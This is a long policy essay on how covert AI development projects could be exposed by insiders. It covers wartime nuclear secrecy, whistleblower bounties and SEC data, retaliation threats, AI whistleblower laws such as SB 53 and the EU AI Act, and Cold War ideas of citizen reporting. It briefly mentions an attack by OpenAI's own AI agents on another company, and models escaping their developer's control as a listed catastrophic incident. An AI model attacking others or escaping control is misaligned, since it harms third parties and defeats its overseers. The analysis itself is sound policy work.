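Georgy Flyorov, the Soviet physicist who wrote to Stalin about the silence of American journals, was unusually well placed to notice it because he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own and expected foreign physicists to be interested. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he was an army lieutenant when he wrote the letter, and the army recalled him from the front in 1943 to work on the bomb, after intelligence confirmed that the West had a project.

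Flyorov was right, but the case for relying on such signs is weaker than it looks. His government already had better evidence, a summary of the British report that John Cairncross had sent in September 1941. Ord writes that other Soviet physicists had drawn the same conclusion in 1940, when well-known American names began to vanish from the journals. At that time the American effort was still a poorly funded committee, and large-scale work did not begin until late 1942. The silence was stronger evidence that American physicists feared a German bomb than that they were building one.

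The silence also had other possible explanations. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, points out that Americans had a good reason not to respond to Soviet research after Stalin signed his pact with Hitler in August 1939. Soviet scientists could also miss openly published work. They took no notice of a 1940 American paper on the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, until spies drew their attention to plutonium three years later.

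Wartime scientists at least had some hope of getting credit for their secret work later. Physical Review, the leading American physics journal, held back several papers on plutonium during the war and printed them in 1946. APS News (2024) describes how the journal's editor had to decide whether it was safe to publish them. A covert AI project could hardly promise its researchers later credit, since their papers would be evidence of a crime.

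People who move together leave a different trace. Everyone at Los Alamos had the same postal address, a box number in Santa Fe. The editor of a science fiction magazine reportedly noticed that a surprising number of his subscribers had moved there.

Removing a sentence from a published report can draw attention to it. Groves published an official account of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report, days after the bombing of Nagasaki. He expected some knowledge to get out as the scientists dispersed, and wanted a clear line between what they could discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing. The first version mentioned by mistake that waste products could shut down a reactor. The second left this out, and Soviet readers who compared the two learned that it was important.

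Published research can also reveal what its authors were not allowed to mention. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the plutonium plant near Ozersk and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government kept quiet about it for three decades. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile, wrote about the disaster in 1976, and some Western experts dismissed the story. He then worked out much of what had happened from Soviet papers about radioactive fish and plants, which described heavily contaminated lakes without explaining the cause.

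An intelligence agency could look for similar traces of an AI project, but it would get many false alarms. Suppose it follows 5,000 researchers, and a tenth of them drop out of sight each year for ordinary reasons, such as a new employer or a long illness. If a covert project recruits 200 of the 5,000, about 680 will drop out of sight that year instead of 500. The agency would probably notice the increase, but fewer than a third of the 680 would be working on the project.

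Ordinary secrecy makes it harder to tell when researchers have joined a secret project. The leading AI companies publish much less than they used to, so a researcher who stops writing papers may just have changed jobs. China's travel limits have a similar effect, perhaps unintentionally. If hundreds of researchers need permission to attend a foreign conference, an observer can learn very little from the absence of 20 who work on something forbidden.

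### Do harsher governments keep secrets better?

An authoritarian state can read its citizens' messages, refuse them passports and punish their families, with little interference from courts or newspapers. The rough leak rate for the Soviet Biopreparat program is several hundred times lower than the one for Los Alamos, but these powers may not explain the whole difference. Many of Biopreparat's staff had little to reveal, and the United States had no spy network in Soviet laboratories to match the one that Soviet intelligence had in America. Ord notes that Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money because appeals to the good of the world worked better. High pay and the fear of prison do little to keep an insider silent if such appeals persuade them.

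Democracies can punish people severely too. Israel imprisoned Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years, and the United States executed two members of the Soviet atomic spy ring, Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, in 1953. But an open society usually can't stop an insider's story from spreading once a newspaper has it.

Harsh states have produced fewer known defectors, but some of them brought out a lot of secret material. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, left in September 1945 with more than 100 secret documents after learning that he was to be sent home. The documents helped expose Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had given the Soviet Union samples of enriched uranium. Gouzenko could not complain to a newspaper in Moscow or resign and live quietly, so he had to either stay silent or break with the state completely. A state that prevents smaller acts of dissent may not learn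 that insiders are unhappy until one of them goes to a foreign government.

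## Do rewards make insiders more likely to report?

Managers of a secret project try to ensure that staff who talk suffer for it. A government that wants to hear from those staff can offset this with a whistleblower bounty, a payment to anyone whose report leads to a successful enforcement action. The United States has long offered such payments, mostly for reports of fraud. They seem to bring out more reports against companies, but it is much less clear that they would do so against a government.

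### An insider's sums

An engineer who reports a covert project may get a reward, and she may feel better for having done it. But she gets the reward only if someone believes her and acts successfully on what she says. Against this she has to set lost income, the risk of prosecution, danger to her family and her loyalty to colleagues. It is artificial to put a price on most of these, but doing so shows how they trade off. She gains by reporting if:

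**chance of payment × reward + moral relief > lost income + prosecution + danger to family + disloyalty**

Each item on the right is an expected cost, meaning its size multiplied by the chance that it happens.

A hypothetical researcher works at an AI company that is secretly breaking a development limit. She thinks that if she reported it, there is a 50% chance her employer would identify her, which would cost her $1 million in future pay. She would pay $500,000 to avoid the legal risk, the danger to her family and the guilt of betraying her colleagues, but she would also pay $400,000 for the clear conscience that reporting would give her. She thinks she would have a 20% chance of collecting a reward.

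AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that arrive in stages over several years, and people who leave early lose the rest. The table's second column assumes that she has $5 million of these unvested shares.

| | No shares | $5m of unvested shares |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of pay | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Expected loss of shares | – | $2.5m |
| Prosecution, family and loyalty | $0.5m | $0.5m |
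| Moral relief | −$0.4m | −$0.4m |
| **Net cost of reporting** | **$0.6m** | **$3.1m** |
| **Reward needed** | **$3m** | **$15.5m** |

The shares make the necessary reward five times larger. A more cautious person would want even more, because she would be trading a likely loss for an unlikely reward. If the money took seven years to arrive and she discounted it by 5% a year, she would need about $22 million. Perfect anonymity would remove most of the costs, but she would still lose $2.5 million if her report succeeded and halved the company's value.

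Companies can also use shares to keep people quiet. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff felt pressure to sign agreements not to criticise the company in order to keep shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the agreements after employees objected publicly. In a July 2024 complaint, employees alleged that the company had made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards, which would reduce the first term in the formula to zero.

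### Two American programmes

The False Claims Act dates from the Civil War, when suppliers were cheating the Union army. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money owes three times the damage, plus penalties. A private person who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf, and the court keeps the case secret while officials decide whether to take it over. If the suit succeeds, the person who brought it receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

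Congress rewrote the False Claims Act's reward rules in 1986 because it believed people would not come forward without a financial incentive, according to the Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020). Some defendants argue that private suits under the Act are unconstitutional, and a federal judge in Florida agreed. An appeals court overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026, according to Littler's *Don’t Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026), but Law360's *11th Circ. Ruling Won't Prevent Qui Tam Constitutional Tests* predicts that the challenges will continue. An AI law that copied the Act would probably face them too.

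The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, runs a newer programme that Congress created in 2010. The insider sends a tip to the agency instead of going to court. If she volunteers original information that leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, she receives between 10% and 30% of what the agency collects. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), all the award money comes from a fund financed by lawbreakers' penalties.

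The SEC's whistleblower programme had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by September 2024 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). The latest year's figures (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026) bring the total to about $2.4 billion in 557 awards.

| Year to 30 September | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255m | $5.4m |
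| 2025 | 48 | $60m | $1.3m |
| 2026 | 65 | $158m | $2.4m |

The latest average award would not quite be enough to persuade the invented researcher, even if she had no shares. The 20% chance of payment assumed for her may also be too high. The SEC turned down 275 people in the 2025 financial year, nearly six for each one it rewarded, and rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of the next year (Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). A good witness probably has better odds than this, because many of the rejected claimants gave the SEC no information it used.

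Rewards also depend on how hard the agency pursues offenders. The SEC won only about $1.1 billion in penalties and repayments in the 2026 financial year, continuing a decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

### Do the payments work?

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009). They collected 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and read about 800 news articles on each to find who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%).

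The researchers tested the effect of money by comparing healthcare with other industries. The government pays for a lot of American healthcare, so fraud there often falls under the False Claims Act, which can reward employees who report it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. The gap remained when they allowed for how heavily the government regulated each industry and how many layers of management its companies had.

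This is good evidence, but it is observational, so healthcare workers may differ from other employees in ways the researchers didn't measure. Employees exposed only 27 of the cases in the whole sample, which excludes frauds that nobody discovered.

In the same study, 82% of the employees whose names became public said that after reporting they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Successful reporters under the False Claims Act received an average of $46.7 million, but there were only three of them, and their cases took five years or more. After a 2002 law gave employees more protection against dismissal, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%. The drop may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that job protection is enough without a financial reward.

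Lawful buyers for a company's secrets are rare where no reward law applies. Dyck and colleagues mention Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, who offered his information to an investor, a newspaper and the government and got almost nothing for it. An AI engineer would do better with unlawful buyers, since a rival developer or a foreign intelligence service might pay well for algorithmic insights. A bounty for reporting to inspectors would at least give her a lawful alternative.

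Rewards may also deter some offences. Several American states have their own versions of the False Claims Act, and Berger and Lee found that these laws deterred more fraud where whistleblowers had stronger financial incentives. They did not measure the laws' costs. If rewards have the same deterrent effect in AI, a bounty could be worth having even if nobody ever collected it, because a manager who expected someone to claim it might not start the project.

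Cartels, in which companies secretly agree to fix prices, are closer to a covert project because usually everyone who knows the secret has broken the law. Since 1993 the US government has promised to let off the first member to confess before an investigation begins. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) fitted a model to 20 years of American cases and estimated that this policy cut the formation of new cartels by 59% and raised the detection rate by 62%. The estimates are indirect because nobody can count undetected cartels.

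*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni et al., 2012) tested rewards for reporting cartels in a laboratory experiment. Leniency alone discouraged people from forming cartels, but the cartels that survived became more stable. When the experimenters also paid people for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level. Such schemes work partly through mistrust, because each member knows that the others have a reason to confess first. Immunity for the first engineer to report a covert AI project might work the same way, provided the others faced a real risk of punishment.

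Rewards don't always make people more willing to report. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel described an employer's wrongdoing to more than 2,000 employees. Different people read about a law that offered a reward, protected them from retaliation, required them to report or fined them for staying silent. When the wrongdoing seemed seriously immoral, a reward added little and could make people less willing to report, and a simple legal duty worked better. A large reward mattered more when the offence seemed minor. The participants were predicting what they would do in an invented case, with no career or $5 million in shares at stake.

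Whether staff would see a covert AI project as seriously immoral probably depends on what they think of the development limit. An engineer who fears superintelligence may need only a safe way to report, while one who regards the limit as pointless bureaucracy might need a large cash reward.

### How threats silence reports

A reward is of little use if the employer can make a bigger threat. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model this as a game between an authority, a possible offender and a witness whom the offender can punish. The offender doesn't see what the witness tells the authority, but does see whether the authority intervenes.

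Suppose inspectors visit a site whenever an insider reports it and never otherwise. A visit then proves that somebody talked, so the manager can threaten to punish the likely suspects if inspectors ever come. If the threat works, nobody reports, no inspectors come and the manager never has to punish anyone. The inspectors might take the silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Inspectors can protect insiders from retaliation by deliberately ignoring some reports and visiting some sites that no one has reported. Suppose they visit 80% of the sites that insiders report and 20% of the rest, and that insiders report one site in 20. Out of 1,000 sites, they would visit 40 because of a report and 190 without one, so only 17% of visits would follow a report. A manager who punished staff after every visit would usually be punishing people who had said nothing. Punishing staff that often would be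 expensive and would give loyal employees a grievance. The threat of punishment would also be a weaker deterrent to reporting, because employees could be punished even if they stayed silent.

The drawback is that inspectors would ignore a fifth of the reports, which is dangerous if a project is moving fast. With a larger budget, they could answer every report and visit a quarter of the other sites, which would hide the reporter equally well. Britain's decoy flights over convoys hid its codebreaking similarly. AI inspectors could also publicly cite satellite images and chip sales records as reasons for a visit.

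Very heavy penalties may add to the problem. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models offenders who can commit several offences and retaliate against witnesses. In the model, if the punishment is severe and a court adds up the accusations to decide whether a defendant committed any offence, the accusations can become almost worthless as evidence. The model concerns courts, but an AI inspectorate that waited for several insiders to accuse the same project might have a similar problem.

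### Could rewards backfire?

Rewards could tempt people to invent stories. Dyck and colleagues looked for this and found that frivolous lawsuits made up a smaller share of cases in healthcare than elsewhere. The SEC has more trouble with the volume of tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 it received in the 2025 financial year. It can bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five that year. An AI inspectorate could also refuse to pay until a visit had confirmed the report, though a visit that found nothing would still take up inspectors' time and might cause a diplomatic row.

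Someone might also help start a covert project, or draw colleagues into one, to report it later. The SEC reduces awards to people who took part in the wrongdoing or profited from it, and did so four times in fiscal year 2025. But excluding every participant would shut out the people who know most. It would be better to pay ordinary engineers in full and refuse only those who planned the project or recruited for it.

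Feldman and Lobel's results suggest that a payment can make people see reporting as a transaction rather than an act of conscience. A government could reduce this effect by describing the payment as compensation for a lost career, and by letting people refuse it or give it away. A small reward is probably the worst choice, because it may discourage idealists without persuading anyone else to report.

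The most serious objection for AI is that a reward based on the size of the penalty grows as the offence gets worse, which gives an insider a reason to wait. The SEC counters this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in the 2025 financial year. Paying only the first insider to report also discourages waiting, because a colleague might report first. If each member of a team of 250 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, an insider who waits a year has a 22% chance of being beaten by a colleague. The prize would have to grow by about 28% a year to make waiting worthwhile. In a team of 50, growth of 5% would be enough, so delay is a bigger danger in small projects. A prize that did not depend on the penalty and shrank with each month of delay would remove the incentive to wait.

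### When the government is the employer

Scher calls the SEC programme a direct model for rewarding people who report secret AI projects, and would add anonymous channels and asylum for the reporter's family. The model fits well when a company breaks its own country's law, because the government could pay the insider a share of the fine or of the money from selling confiscated chips. At about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would be worth roughly $310 million new. A reward of a tenth of that, about $31 million, would be twice what the hypothetical researcher needed.

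A secret state project offers no such pool of money, because a government will not fine itself and foreign inspectors can't make it pay. In one recent case, the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had saved its staff a lot of time, but under its rules the whistleblower received nothing at the time because the agency had not yet collected any money from the offender.

Other governments would therefore have to promise a fixed sum from their own budgets. The United States has paid informants large sums before. In 2003 it paid $30 million to an informant who revealed where Saddam Hussein's two sons were hiding, and the New York Times reported in 2008 that the CIA had paid the Tinners as much as $10 million for their help against the Khan network. A $100 million prize would be less than 1% of the cost of the 500,000 H100-equivalents in Plan A's covert project, at the same price per chip.

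Raising the money for a reward would be easier than making the reward attractive. Reporting a state project to foreigners may count as treason, and an engineer couldn't use the money in prison. Suppose she sees a 30% chance of arrest and would need $50 million to accept the sentence. With the same 20% chance of payment, she would need a reward of $75 million to offset that risk alone. Halving the risk of arrest would reduce that amount by $37.5 million. Some people wouldn't endanger their families for any amount of money, so only a safe way out would make a difference to them.

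But rewards might work better on the staff of a covert project than on most employees. If people with strong objections refuse to join, those who remain will include many who came for the pay, and a better offer could persuade some of them to report. The managers could respond by withholding part of everyone's pay until the work was finished. This would make reporting more costly for the staff, just as the researcher's shares did. Promising 250 people $5 million each would cost $1.25 billion, but only if the project lasted long enough to pay it.

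## What protection does the law give people who report?

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A.

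That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They wrote that whistleblower law was little help because it focused on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were legal.

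Most American whistleblower laws protect workers who report a breach of a specific rule. Forty-four states also restrict dismissals that harm the public interest, but Wilson and colleagues note that courts have expected the worker to name a specific law the employer broke. The OpenAI staff who complained to the SEC in July 2024 therefore had to present a safety problem as a financial one. They argued that a company misleads its investors when it breaks its public promises about safety. By that logic, staff at an equally reckless company that had made no such promises would have had no violation to report.

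A development limit would close much of this gap. An engineer would no longer have to persuade anyone that a training run was dangerous, only that it was bigger than the law allowed. California's general whistleblower law, for instance, already protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. But an international agreement might not be enough by itself, because many treaties don't bind companies until a legislature turns them into national law. If a government signed such a treaty but didn't pass that law, its engineers would have roughly the same protection Kokotajlo had in 2024.

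### The main laws and bills

The table shows the position at the start of December 2026. None of these laws or bills requires anyone to pay a reward.

| Law or bill | Status | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Employees who handle the risk of serious incidents | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
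| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nobody specifically | – | – | – |
| EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive | In force; the two have worked together since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, some relatives | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer, national authorities, the EU's AI Office; the public in some cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
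| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Proposed | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; dangers the company has handled badly | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Job back, double back pay, damages |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Proposed | Nobody specifically | – | – | – |

The European Union protects the widest range of people. Its AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened an online channel in November 2025 where insiders can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The Directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, which SB 53 and the American whistleblower bill do not. But the AI Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the market or into use, so a covert project that kept its model in the laboratory might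 not break the Act.

### California's covered employees

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its whistleblower section, reproduced in full in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), bars developers from punishing "covered employees" for reporting, or from using contracts to stop them. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. Directors see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them personally. If the company's leaders had ordered a covert project, they could easily learn through this channel that an employee was unhappy.

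Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, argues that such a high and uncertain bar could discourage reports. It also points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

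SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two, OpenAI and xAI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A company could therefore exceed the treaty's limit fiftyfold without coming under SB 53, and its staff would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

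Critics also object that SB 53 covers too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. AI companies often hire contractors to test whether models are safe, so this change excludes people who may see a danger early. The law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks a court could interpret that to include anyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team.

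In defence of SB 53, every employee can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of it, including a false statement about safety or a failure to report an incident. LawAI adds that the staff who handle serious incidents are probably the best judges of catastrophic risk, so their reports should be better informed. The first defence is a good one if a development limit exists, because any employee could then report an illegal training run, whatever her job. But the general law also leaves out contractors, and a covert project might rely on hundreds of them for its building, cooling and data.

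### New York drops its protections

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and company officers who reported safety concerns. The amended version, signed in March 2026, has no such section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk also found no whistleblower protections in the final law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates their removal to an earlier amendment.

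New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a serious danger to the public even if nothing illegal has happened. A contractor who discovered a covert project might be safer reporting it in New York than in California, although only California has a whistleblower law written for AI.

### Two bills in Congress

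Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would protect staff who report a breach of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, had proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues think the amendment gives the proposal its best chance of a vote.

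Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but would like to change it. They object that it protects a warning about a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond", so an employer could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the warning had no protection. They would also extend the bill to outside evaluators, who may work inside a developer without being its employees or contractors. Neither gap would matter much to an employee who reported a breach of a federal development limit, because the bill covers breaches of federal law separately.

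The FRONTIER Act would set national safety rules for the largest developers and require independent audits, a requirement OpenAI supports, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). An earlier draft by the same lead sponsors, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a section on protecting whistleblowers, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the new bill lists none. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

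That complaint is slightly too strong for California, where the state's general law would still protect employees who reported a breach of the new federal rules. But the FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on transparency and incident reporting, including much of SB 53, so staff would have fewer state rules whose breach they could report. In states with weaker general laws, they might have no protection when they reported a breach of the federal rules.

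LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to committees on 23 July. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will take the majority that month, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026).

### What a successful claim is worth

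A law against retaliation lets someone seek compensation after her employer dismisses her for reporting, but it doesn't prevent the dismissal. AI companies pay so much in shares that the usual compensation may fall far short of her loss. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give her double her lost pay, but Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether this kind of remedy includes unvested shares.

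The hypothetical researcher with $5 million of unvested shares needed a reward of $15.5 million to make reporting worthwhile. If a law gave her a 60% chance of recovering her lost pay but not her shares, she would still need $14 million. If she had the same chance of recovering both, $6.5 million would be enough. Establishing that the law covers unvested shares would therefore help her more than a generous rule on back pay.

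Fines for retaliation are small. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for it, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A large developer has revenue of at least $500 million a year, so the retaliation fine is at most 0.002% of its annual revenue. Gitau and colleagues suggest penalties of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, which would be $5 million for a developer with revenue of $500 million.

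Claims can also take years. John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing, waited nearly four years for the US Department of Labor to investigate his retaliation complaint, and another three to give evidence, according to Wilson and colleagues. He died in 2024 with the case unresolved. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would send complaints to the same department. A covert project could finish its work in that time, and its other staff would have watched a colleague wait for years without a job. SB 53, by contrast, lets a court intervene early if there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated. The court must also consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence.

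Foreign researchers who lose their jobs for reporting may also have to leave the country. Someone on an H-1B visa, a common US permit for skilled workers, usually has no more than 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to forbid employers from using a worker's immigration status to retaliate. Without such a rule, an employer could threaten a Chinese or Indian engineer with the loss of their visa as well as their salary.

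### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers published a letter disputing this and said the dismissals had discouraged others from speaking freely about safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave few details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

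Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit it had brought in to investigate an attack by its own AI agents on another company. He said talking to METR was his job. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch and his co-authors, who campaign for whistleblowers, side with the researchers, but outsiders don't have enough evidence to judge.

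Even if the researchers' account is right, whistleblower law might not help them. SB 53 protects reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not reports to METR. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has much the same gap. The researchers would have a better claim if they had also warned their managers about a serious danger and could show that OpenAI dismissed them partly for that warning.

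In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

Retaliation cases depend on the employer's motive, which is hard to prove. Under SB 53, an employee need only show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The managers of a covert project could often produce such evidence, because an engineer who collects documents for an inspector will almost certainly break a rule on sensitive information.

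### When the employer is the state

All these laws restrict what an employer may do to a worker. They would be most useful against a company hiding a project from its own government. If the government runs the project, the authorities that should protect a worker who reports it may prosecute her instead.

SB 53 and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) both exclude lawful activity by the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A secret federal project could break an international agreement and still be lawful under U.S. law if Congress had never turned the agreement into law. In Europe, the AI Act does not apply to systems built only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Whistleblower Directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws.

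An American with a security clearance can lawfully report a classified programme to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside a government agency, and in some cases to the intelligence committees in Congress. The law bars agencies from withdrawing her clearance in retaliation, but she generally can't go to court if they do. The people who receive her report may themselves have approved the programme. Inspectors general also aren't fully independent of the president. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night.

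If she goes to a newspaper or a foreign inspector instead, she risks prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917. Courts have not let defendants argue that their disclosures served the public. Thomas Drake, an NSA employee who raised the alarm before Edward Snowden did, complained through official channels before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010. A year later they dropped the charges in return for a guilty plea to a minor offence, but by then he had lost his career.

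Private contractors do much of the US government's technical work. In April 2026 the Senate took up a bill to protect contractors who report wrongdoing from retaliation ordered by a federal official, according to congress.wiki (2026). The bill was on the House's list for 30 November, according to Newsroom America (2026). But the main existing law on contractors doesn't cover those who work for intelligence agencies, which might well run a covert AI project.

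A Chinese engineer would be in more danger. China's law on state secrets covers science and technology as well as military matters, and officials decide what counts as secret in unclear cases. The sentence for giving state secrets to a foreign organisation is usually five to ten years in prison, but in the worst cases it can be life imprisonment or death. In March 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced a death sentence for a former engineer at a research institute who had sold secrets to foreign spies. He acted for money, but the law has no exception for someone who acts out of conscience or who tells an international inspector.

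Her position would be different if a private company had broken China's own rules. Chinese regulators welcome some reports about companies, and pay for them in fields such as food safety. The government would presumably want to know about a developer that was defying it. But an engineer may not be able to tell whether her employer is hiding a project from the government or running it on the government's behalf. If she reports a project that the government is behind, she will reveal to its sponsor that she is willing to talk.

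## Could ordinary citizens be asked to report violations by their own state?

A law against retaliation does little to protect someone who works for the government. Since the 1940s, several scientists and lawyers have proposed addressing this in arms control through a disarmament treaty that would oblige each government to allow, or even require, its citizens to report violations to international inspectors. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left Los Alamos in 1944, later named the idea societal verification.

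### Proposals from the Cold War

The physicist Leo Szilard raised the idea of citizens reporting their own state's violations in a 1946 essay, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023). Lewis Bohn wrote a memorandum on it at RAND in 1956. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes his approach, which was to look for violations "in people, not in places". A missile factory and a germ laboratory need different detectors, but both have staff who know about the work there.

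Bohn later wanted every treaty member to make it a crime to break the agreement or to hide knowledge of a violation from the inspectors. Under this proposal, a government that failed to publicise the law would commit a major violation.

Seymour Melman, an engineering professor at Columbia University, independently developed a similar plan, which he called "inspection by the people". In *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), he proposed that the treaty make reporting an explicit duty. Inspectors would get broadcasting time and newspaper space to explain the agreement and describe the signs of secret weapons work. Citizens would write to them by ordinary post. To check that the government wasn't interfering with the mail, the inspectors would keep posting test letters to themselves from all over the country. They would automatically protect anyone who reported, and might help them move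 abroad.

The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wrote a duty to report violations into a draft revision of the United Nations Charter. They saw their work as "constitutional legislation" for the world, according to WFM Canada's *The Clark-Sohn Plan*. Anyone who knew of a violation would have to report it immediately to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would make rules on rewards for informants and on asylum for them and their families. No country could penalise an informant, directly or indirectly.

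Szilard described a more detailed scheme in his story *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961; Distributed Proofreaders Canada e-book, 2019). At a fictional disarmament conference in 1987, the Russians propose that their leader tell the nation that any secret violation must be the work of overzealous subordinates and that patriots should report it. The government could then treat a report as exposing disobedient officials rather than itself.

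An informant could go to an inspectors' office with his family and make a statement. If the inspectors thought it revealed a violation, the government would immediately deposit $1 million with them, and would get the money back only by proving the report wrong. The informant could then take his family and the money abroad. If he stayed, he would visit the inspectors every six months to show that he was alive and free, and collect an instalment each time. Arresting or shooting him would be another violation, and whoever reported it would also earn $1 million.

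Szilard's Russians warn that such reporting might work only if countries had no military secrets. As long as a country moved its legal missiles around to protect them from attack, it could not let informants reveal where they were. A conference paper suggests letting governments monitor informants as they report. That would protect the missiles but also identify the informant to the people she was accusing.

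### How many people would know?

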